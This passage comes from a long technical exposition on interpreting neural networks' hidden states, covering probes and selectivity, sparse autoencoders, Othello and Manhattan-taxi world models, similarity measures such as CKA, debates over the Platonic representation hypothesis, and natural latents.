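Recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a single running state, predicted equally well. Researchers could also read the walker's grid position and the time from that state, where they were mixed with other information. The recurrent networks had no separate stage that stored little more than position and time, so the task alone doesn't explain why the transformers had one.

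## Finding out what a network's hidden states represent

Researchers could find the grid walker's position in a network's hidden states because they knew what to look for. A probe tests whether a guessed quantity is recoverable from the states, and an intervention tests whether the network relies on it. When researchers have no guess, they can use a sparse autoencoder to get a list of candidates.

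### Probes and the work they do themselves

To train a probe, researchers run many inputs through a network, record a hidden state for each, and label it with the value of the quantity they are looking for. They then fit a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the state without changing the network's weights, and test the probe on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies.

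A high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" even if the network stored only the word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so the probe must learn them itself. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe gets 97 per cent of the real labels right and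 92 per cent of the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as more flexible ones and had higher selectivity.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the two tasks also differ because only the real one requires attention to context. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation.

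Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a control for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

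Selectivity also doesn't show how much of the answer is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe's score with a *floor*, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible from all of it. In one test, a network takes the results of several studies and estimates the effect they all measured. To weight the studies properly, it has to estimate how much the true effect varies between them. Garg probed for the total weight and used the studies' reported error margins to set the floor.

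On data like the training data, the probe's *R*² was 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82. On data with noisier studies, the probe scored only 0.40, which looks as if the representation had got worse. But the floor was now 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47. The probe's share of the distance from floor to ceiling was

(0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before, and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after.

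The new data contained less that could be inferred, and the network had kept about the same share of it as before. Garg also rechecked four influential studies of language models and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results but not others.

### What a successful edit shows

A network may never use the information that a probe finds. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed a fruit on each square of a grid and gave language models a list of the fruits that a random walker passed. The models then had to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given one. Linear probes could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without worked examples from other grids in the prompt, but the models' answers were much better with the examples.

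Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that carried the grid. This hurt performance more when the prompt included examples, even after they allowed for the damage done by erasing random directions. The grid was present in both cases, but the models relied on it more when they had examples.

Besides erasing a direction, researchers can add one to a hidden state or swap part of one state for part of another. If the network's behaviour changes as predicted, and random edits of the same size do not have this effect, the network responds to that direction. But it may not use the direction that way on ordinary inputs, because an edit, like the flexible alignment maps, can create a state that no input would produce.

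A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Matsutani and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each erasure and erased what it found, up to 20 times.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to copy another network's hidden states by way of a long list of features. It has a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, often 30 or more times as many as the state has dimensions. For each state *x*, it gives every direction a strength *z* of zero or more, and rebuilds the state as

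*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and *λ* sets its weight. If a network stores many features in superposition but only a few are present in any one text, researchers hope the dictionary will contain those features. They then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. One entry from a language model, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

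The penalty introduces its own artefacts. If a state consists of a single dictionary direction at strength 1, the best coefficient *z* minimises (1 − *z*)² + *λz*. This gives *z* = 1 − *λ*/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength by *λ*/2.

The penalty can also favour features that the network doesn't have. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a text with both A and B has the state (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Rebuilding this state exactly from A and B requires a strength of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2*λ*. A single entry for "A and B together" would rebuild it equally well with a penalty of *λ*. If the two features often occur together and the dictionary has room, training will favour the combined entry.

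Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional states, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were far more common than others, as features are in real text. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the states. The best recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

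For real language models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. The partly random versions did about as well on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. In one of these versions, the directions could move up to 37 degrees from where they began, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is enough to turn a random direction noticeably towards a meaningful one. The result still shows that these tests barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one.

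### The design decides which shapes it can find

The design of a sparse autoencoder also builds in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the set of states that can activate an entry. In the standard design, this set is all the states on one side of a flat cut, so an entry can isolate a concept only if a flat cut separates it from all the others. The TopK design replaces the penalty with a rule that exactly *k* entries are active for every state, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

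They tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, each of which stood for a concept. Some clusters lay far out, where a straight line could separate them from the rest, while others lay near the middle, surrounded by neighbours. They measured how well one entry matched one concept, with a maximum score of 1. The standard design scored 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. A new design called SpaDE, which activates entries by distance instead of direction, scored 1 for both.

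For the second assumption, they used concepts that took up between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80 per cent of a concept's variation only when *k* was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. SpaDE adapted to each concept, but it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into several. The choice of autoencoder therefore affects what researchers find, and they have to make it without knowing how the network's concepts are arranged.

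Autoencoders have particular trouble with curved arrangements of hidden states, which they tend to break up. The days of the week, for example, form a loop in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, could change the model's predictions smoothly by moving a hidden state from one day towards the next. Some autoencoder entries respond to a short stretch of the curve, while others overlap or respond to several things. The reconstruction preserves the geometry, but a researcher who inspects entries one at a time will miss it. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of these shapes by looking for groups of entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

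### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature the autoencoders found, then had to use the description to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

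A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one particular word. The feature is easy to describe correctly, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found, however, that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

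### The board inside Othello networks

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games. Each token stood for a square, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and probes could recover the state of the board from its hidden states.

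Telling empty squares from full ones is easy because discs never leave the board. Apart from the four squares that start with discs, a square is empty until its token appears in the list. In Garg's terms, the floor for this task is very high. Colour is harder to determine, since a disc can change colour many times.

Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the disc colours, which raised the worry that the probes might be computing the colours themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes are enough if they label discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes failed because they labelled discs as black or white. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. If the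 network stores whose disc it is and whose turn it is along separate directions, a linear probe can't combine them to get the colour, because no weighted sum can compute whether two binary values differ.

The network also uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Researchers can change one of the current player's discs to the opponent's in that representation by replacing the hidden state *h* with *h* + *γw*, where *w* is the probe's direction for "this square is the opponent's" and *γ* sets the strength of the change. The network's predictions then shift towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

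Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used such edits to test whether a network that learns two games represents the board separately for each. They mixed ordinary Othello with variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. In the variants, edits made with probes trained on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as edits made with probes trained on the variants themselves, so the network seems to use much the same format for both games. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers together and caution that this may be too strong an intervention. The result is therefore better evidence that the format is shared than of how any single layer uses it.

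Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the game's rules as well as the board in the network's hidden states. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing, or was out of turn. A second detector, which needed no labelled examples of illegal moves, compared how far the hidden state moved from one turn to the next with the usual distance in legal games. It gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. This rose to about 75 per cent when they measured distance in the best of eight sparse autoencoders. They did not edit the hidden states, so the network may not use these signs of illegality.

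Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that the network has a board and uses it, and asks what else follows. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so both can find routes nobody has asked for before. When both then receive reports about a new set of passages, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No question about the old map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, reading and editing the board shows what the trained network can do with Othello, but not whether it could work out the board of an unfamiliar game.

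### A street map rebuilt from routes

Researchers can also ignore the hidden states and infer a network's map from its behaviour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes, and another learned from random walks. Nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal.

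Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a network represents the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore devised stricter tests. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations should be possible after both. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the others 0.10 or less. In the *detour* test, the researchers sometimes forced the network to take the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. When they did this at 1 per cent of moves, a network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 66 per cent of the time, down from 99. At 10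 per cent of moves, the figure was 6 per cent. The random-walk network was much more robust, but still fell to 51 per cent when they forced three-quarters of its moves.

Finally, they rebuilt the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route wouldn't fit otherwise. In the resulting map, streets crossed over one another and some pointed in impossible directions. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map rebuilt from those routes was far closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the city's street map.

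But they also found that a linear probe could read the current intersection from the random-walk network's hidden states 99 per cent of the time.

### The map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) followed up that clue in the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They identified the taxi's position in new journeys by finding the closest average. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

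To test whether the network used these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but on different sides of it. When the taxi reached the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the hidden state and added the second's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then output the move that led from the second intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time with random intersections. Directions from a trained linear probe worked in at most 59 per cent of trials, though the probe read positions almost as well as the averages did. So directions that work well for reading a hidden state may work less well for changing it.

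To test whether the network represents streets as well as intersections, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, fed the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93 per cent. Linear probes that predicted where each move would lead were right 89 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training. These figures are high for a choice among 4,516 intersections, but the evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections.

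The network also has what they call a goal compass, a plane in the space of hidden states in which the angle gives the direction of the destination. When they erased it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. The network's ability to make legal moves is therefore separate from its ability to head towards a destination.

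### How the taxi loses its place

The network stores its 4,516 intersections in superposition, mostly within 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose a wrong intersection has an overlap of 0.65 with the right one. If the signal for the right intersection has strength 500, the wrong one gets a reading of 0.65 × 500 = 325, and noise has to add more than 175 to push it above the right one. If the signal drops to 200, the wrong one gets a reading of 130, and noise only has to add more than 70.

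These mistakes are often harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network mistakes one for another, the taxi will still make a legal move, and the network can then recover using the positions it stored at earlier moves. The risk is greatest when the signal is so weak that the network confuses the intersection with a quite different one.

The illegal moves happened mostly on journeys unlike those in training. The typical training journey started 9 moves from its destination, while the typical journey behind the rebuilt map started 32 moves away. Beckmann and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the illegal moves happened in states late in a journey but still far from the destination, although these made up only 5 per cent of all states on such journeys.

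They tested this explanation by repairing the hidden states just before illegal moves. In cases where a similar but wrong intersection had taken over, clearing the noise removed 80 per cent of the probability of an illegal move, and strengthening the right signal removed 56 per cent. Random edits of the same size did much less. They then reinforced the correct position after every move:

| Test | Before | With the correct position reinforced |
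|---|---|---|
| Journeys without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair supplies the taxi's true position at every step, so it shows that the network can use this information when it is clear, but not that the network could have found it on its own. With the repair, more than a quarter of the detour journeys still fail.

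### Judging a map by its routes

Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered a map if its outputs allow every route that is possible in the city and no others. The random-walk network failed by that definition, and Beckmann and colleagues do not show otherwise. They object to inferring from bad routes that the network's internal map is bad. A driver with an accurate map will also try to make impossible turns if she is wrong about where she is, just as an engineer can misread a good model of a bay.

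The two faults are easy to confuse in the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the hidden states after both routes identified the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. A pair passes only if the network gives reasonable probability to every move in 30 continuations, each up to about 85 moves long. If each move had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, only 8 per cent of pairs would pass. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the hidden states still identified where both routes had ended.

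For the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the conclusion drawn from their behaviour looks right. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in them. These networks scored well below the random-walk network in both studies. The size of the gap depends partly on the method, since the linear probes in the 2024 study read the current position in these networks more than 90 per cent of the time.

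Behaviour can also reveal faults that probes miss. Vafa and colleagues compared two Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games, which looked alike on probes and next-move tests. When forced to make detours, the first still played nearly perfect games, while the second failed at once. Among the taxi networks, a smaller one trained on random walks had a map about as good as the larger one's, but it lost its place a third as often and completed 78 per cent of detour journeys, compared with 63 per cent for the larger network.

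## Whether different systems arrive at the same representation

The two taxi networks trained on random walks, though of different sizes, both ended up with usable maps of Manhattan. If systems built in very different ways share a structure, that structure probably comes from the object, because different media would likely add different artefacts.

Suppose an artefact has a one in ten chance of appearing in any given system. Three independent systems will all show it one time in a thousand, but if it comes from a part that all three copied from the same source, they will all show it one time in ten.

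The biologist Richard Levins applied this reasoning to models of ecosystems in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) quote his summary that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every ecosystem model makes false simplifications, so he compared models that make different ones. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

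The philosopher Michael Weisberg argues that this kind of comparison supports the claim that if something has the models' common structure, then, other things being equal, it will also have the result they share. One of his examples is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, predator numbers hold steady when there are just enough prey for predator births to match deaths. The pesticide raises predator deaths, so this balance requires more prey. Prey numbers hold steady when there are just enough predators to eat the surplus young, and the pesticide reduces that surplus. The model therefore predicts more prey and fewer predators, and it still does if we add a limit on the prey's food. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober object that comparing models adds no observations, so the models could all be wrong.

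Different systems are most likely to arrive at the same representation when they share code, design or training data. Research centres often build climate models from the same code. Several European models use the same ocean component, NEMO, so a fault in it could make them all wrong in the same way. Neural networks also have similar designs and learn from overlapping parts of the internet. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that completely independent training data is unattainable for today's large networks.

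### Measuring similarity

Two networks can have hidden states of different lengths, and nothing says which number in one corresponds to which in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same items and compare the relations among the resulting states, as Shepard and Chipman did with the shapes of US states. These are three common measures:

- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of items in each network and correlates the two lists. A common version uses only the rank order of the distances.
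- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) first subtracts the average state from every state. For every pair of items, including each item with itself, it then multiplies the two states number by number and adds up the products. This gives a table *K* for one network and *L* for the other, and CKA = Σ*KL* / √(Σ*K*² × Σ*L*²), where each sum runs over all the entries.
- *Nearest-neighbour overlap* finds each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and averages the share that they have in common.

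Suppose networks P, Q and R each represent a cat, a dog and a car by a single number.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | RSA with P | CKA with P | Overlap with P (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 11 | 1 | −1 | 0.12 | 0 |

Q puts the dog four times as far from the cat as P does. This doesn't affect RSA or neighbour overlap, because the distances are in the same order. After centring, P's numbers are −4, −3 and 7 and Q's are −5, −1 and 6, so CKA falls slightly, to 65²/(74 × 62) = 0.92.

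That score is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because with so few items even unrelated networks look fairly similar. If we match P's three items with Q's in all six possible ways, most of them wrong, CKA averages exactly 0.5.

All three measures ignore differences in the rotation or scale of the states. A looser measure that allowed any linear map could match almost anything when there are few items, which is Newman's problem again. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge whether networks are converging without first stating which differences count. A high score also doesn't settle what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that such measures can't distinguish a representation of one thing from a representation of "this or that", as in the brain cells that respond to both faces and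 electrical outlets.

### Networks that look alike but compute different things

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, an easy one that a weighted sum could answer and a hard one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. Yet the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in its last hidden layer, and the answer to the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

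Suppose a network computes an easy feature and a hard one. The two are independent and have perpendicular directions, and the easy one accounts for 10 times as much variation as the hard one. If we ignore the rest of the variation, the CKA similarity score between this network and one that computes only the easy feature is 10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995. With a network that computes only the hard feature, it is 1/√(10² + 1²) = 0.10. The second score suggests that the network hardly computes the hard feature, even though it computes both.

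Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Networks trained on both an easy and a hard question looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. Some networks trained only on hard questions looked more like networks trained on easy questions than like other networks trained on the same hard questions.

This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the variation. The gap narrowed when networks were trained on the hard question first. A hard feature can also have several formats that no linear map converts into each other, so two networks may store it differently.

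Encryption is the extreme case, because two computers using different secrets could carry out the same steps while their internal states had nothing visibly in common. In *homomorphic encryption*, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and gets the encrypted answer without ever decrypting them. A toy version that can only add hides each number by adding a secret number and keeping the last two digits. With secrets 58 and 91, 3 becomes 61 and 4 becomes 95. The computer adds 61 and 95 and keeps the last two digits, 56. Anyone who knows the secrets can add them in the same way to get 49, then subtract this from 56 to get the answer, 7. Full schemes can carry out any calculation.

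Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why brains and trained networks settle on simpler formats. They suggest that the similarities researchers do find may arise because learning systems face the same constraints, or because the systems mainly share the easiest features, which dominate the similarity scores.

Shared design can also produce similarity without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports higher CKA between language models with random weights than between trained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks share features far more than expected by chance. But these features predicted people's similarity judgements 35 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for trained networks and 33 per cent for chance, so shared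 design explains little of what trained networks have in common with people.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them increasingly recover the world that produced them.

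Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also took captioned images from Wikipedia, showed the images to vision networks, and gave the captions to language models. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision networks. The score reached only 0.16, which means that an average of about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score shows poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

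They propose three causes of convergence:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Training favours simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

Like Dalla Riva's theorem about perception, the argument from many tasks explains why networks would keep the same distinctions, but not why they would arrange them the same way.

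For the arrangement, Huh and colleagues have a separate argument about networks that learn which things occur together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity such a network gives to *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

If sand and waves each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they appear together in 5 per cent, their similarity is log 5. This similarity would be the same for a network that learned from photographs and one that learned from descriptions, provided every scene has exactly one photograph and one description.

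Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues question whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, or whether a picture can express a belief in freedom of speech. They found that longer captions, which leave out less, made language models' representations more similar to those of vision networks.

Networks trained only on text arranged colour names much as people perceive the colours, and so did a method based on which colours occur near each other in photographs. This is good evidence that different media can yield the same structure, although the people who wrote the text could see, so human vision may have shaped what they wrote. Among language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics clustered reliably in three of four models, but disguised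 synonyms did so in only one. That suggests the models share statistics about which words appear together more than an understanding of what the words mean.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more similar simply because they are larger. The average CKA between randomly matched items is

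√(*d*₁*d*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of items and *d*₁ and *d*₂ measure how many dimensions each network's states effectively use. With 1,024 items, this is about 0.10 if both networks use 100 dimensions and 0.39 if both use 400. Average neighbour overlap by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the number of dimensions. Deeper networks have a further advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score.

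To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times, find the best score each time, and set a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. In 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that global convergence largely disappears and that networks converge only on which items are near each other. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

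A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though, and the correction may distort it. If a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.30, the raw score rises with size but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold depends on the layers that score highest by chance, which may not be the layers with the highest real score. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, calibration preserved the direction of the CKA trend in all four families they studied.

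Mixing up layers can't be the whole explanation, because calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the best score also reversed the trend, to −0.88, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. That family also had only three model sizes. Their conclusion that global convergence remains an open question seems right. They also found that the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on a routine step that limits extreme values. In another family, omitting that step changed the correlation between overlap and model size from 0.84 to −0.92 in the middle layers.

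### How near is a near neighbour?

With only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent and are not very close to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the image nearest to a photograph of a car may show another car at the same angle, while the caption nearest to the photograph's caption names the same model. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

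When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language networks stayed stable. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise found much stronger agreement about the centres of clusters than within them.

Koepke and colleagues used RSA and long captions to compare agreement between vision and language with agreement between two vision networks. Agreement between vision and language was 77 to 85 per cent as high for images within one category, but only 51 to 58 per cent as high for the whole collection. So even in their own results, agreement does not always fall furthest short on the details within categories.

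*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that convergence is only local. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of which items are related with global measures that also depend on distances. The new paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In network P above, this tree links the cat to the dog and the dog to the car. Across the same 204 pairs of networks, the share of links that two trees had in common rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

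But the tree captures less global structure than it seems to, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. If it left out such a link, adding it and removing the item's longer link in the resulting loop would make the tree shorter. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language networks were nearest-neighbour links. The networks shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with size.

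You and colleagues also tested whether the lengths of shared links agree. At one setting, a link 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other, after adjusting for scale, counts for 39 per cent of its full value. Average scores fell to 39 per cent of their original level for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. Lengths that typically differed by 10 per cent would produce roughly these scores, so the distances disagree only by a fairly strict standard. The trend with model size weakened as the standard became stricter, which is stronger evidence against convergence on distances.

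### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask under what conditions two models must share a hidden variable, however differently they work. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas. Each model explains the observations with hidden variables of its own. Their theorem guarantees that Bob's hidden variable determines Alice's if three conditions hold:

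- *Agreement*: both models make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- *Mediation*: in each model, anyone who knows the hidden variable learns nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁.
- *Redundancy*: Alice's hidden variable can be worked out from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

This is because *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal whether Alice's variable is high or low. If Bob's variable left that open, someone who knew Bob's variable could learn it from *X*₁, and would then know something new about *X*₂. Mediation rules this out, since *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂ once we know Bob's variable.

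The guarantee also requires the redundancy condition. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be determined by each one alone.

A variable that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a *natural latent*. For a gas in equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. We get nearly the same estimate of it from any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part from those in another. So if a physicist with quite different concepts found a variable that explained the connection between the parts, we could derive the temperature from that variable.

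Often no variable meets these conditions, so there is no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days, and they agree 90 per cent of the time. Any variable that could always be worked out from either report alone would have to be the same every day, so it couldn't explain why the reports usually agree. Alice can use one station's report as her hidden variable, and Bob can use the other's. Their models make identical predictions, but Bob's variable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

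The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Either batch is almost always enough to tell whether most flips in the first were heads. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, because only coins very close to fair leave much doubt. Any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must therefore determine the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

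Image and language networks don't clearly meet the conditions, since they predict different things. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The translation may be hard to find and the two representations may look different, as they would if Bob's variable were encrypted. In a milder example from *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), researchers trained the same image classifier twice. The two versions performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses.

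The theorem also doesn't require the shared predictions to be right. If Alice and Bob both learned about the gas from the same faulty thermometer, their hidden variables could translate perfectly even though Alice and Bob were both wrong about the gas's temperature.
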